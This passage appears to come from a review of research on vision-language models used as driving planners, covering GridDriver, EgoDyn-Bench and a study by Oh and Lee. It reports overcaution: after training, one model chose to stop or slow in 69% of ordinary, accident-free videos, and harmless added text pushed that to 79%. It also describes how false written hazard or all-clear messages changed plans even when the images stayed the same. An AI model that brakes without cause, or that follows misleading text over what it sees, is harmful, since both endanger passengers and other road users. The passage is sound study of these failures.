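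Text does steer some other planners, even when it contradicts the image. *GridDriver* (2026) describes a model whose plans became shorter after a false written hazard warning and longer after a false message that the way was clear, although the images and weights stayed the same. *EgoDyn-Bench* (2026) reports a preference for text in questions about the car's own motion. One model scored 59.6% with a written record of the car's path and 38.9% with video frames. Adding the frames to the text raised scores by at most 2.6 points. This preference is sensible for such questions because a written path states the motion almost directly, but it could be harmful if the model also makes little use of the images when driving.

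Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, combined both kinds of test. They showed vision-language models the moments before a recorded accident and asked whether to stop, slow down or continue. Then they masked the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or part of the background. One model changed its decision in 45.7%, 45.7% and 45.8% of cases respectively, and most of the other models showed similarly little difference between the masks. People changed their decisions much more often when the mask covered the cause. The models changed their decisions so often when only background was masked that they may have been reacting to the mask itself.

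Oh and Lee also trained the models to reason about what would have prevented an accident. This made them more cautious but no better at choosing when to be cautious. In ordinary driving videos without an accident, one model chose to stop or slow down 25% of the time before this training and 69% after it. Adding text about a hazard raised the rate from 69% to 72%, but adding harmless text raised it to 79%.
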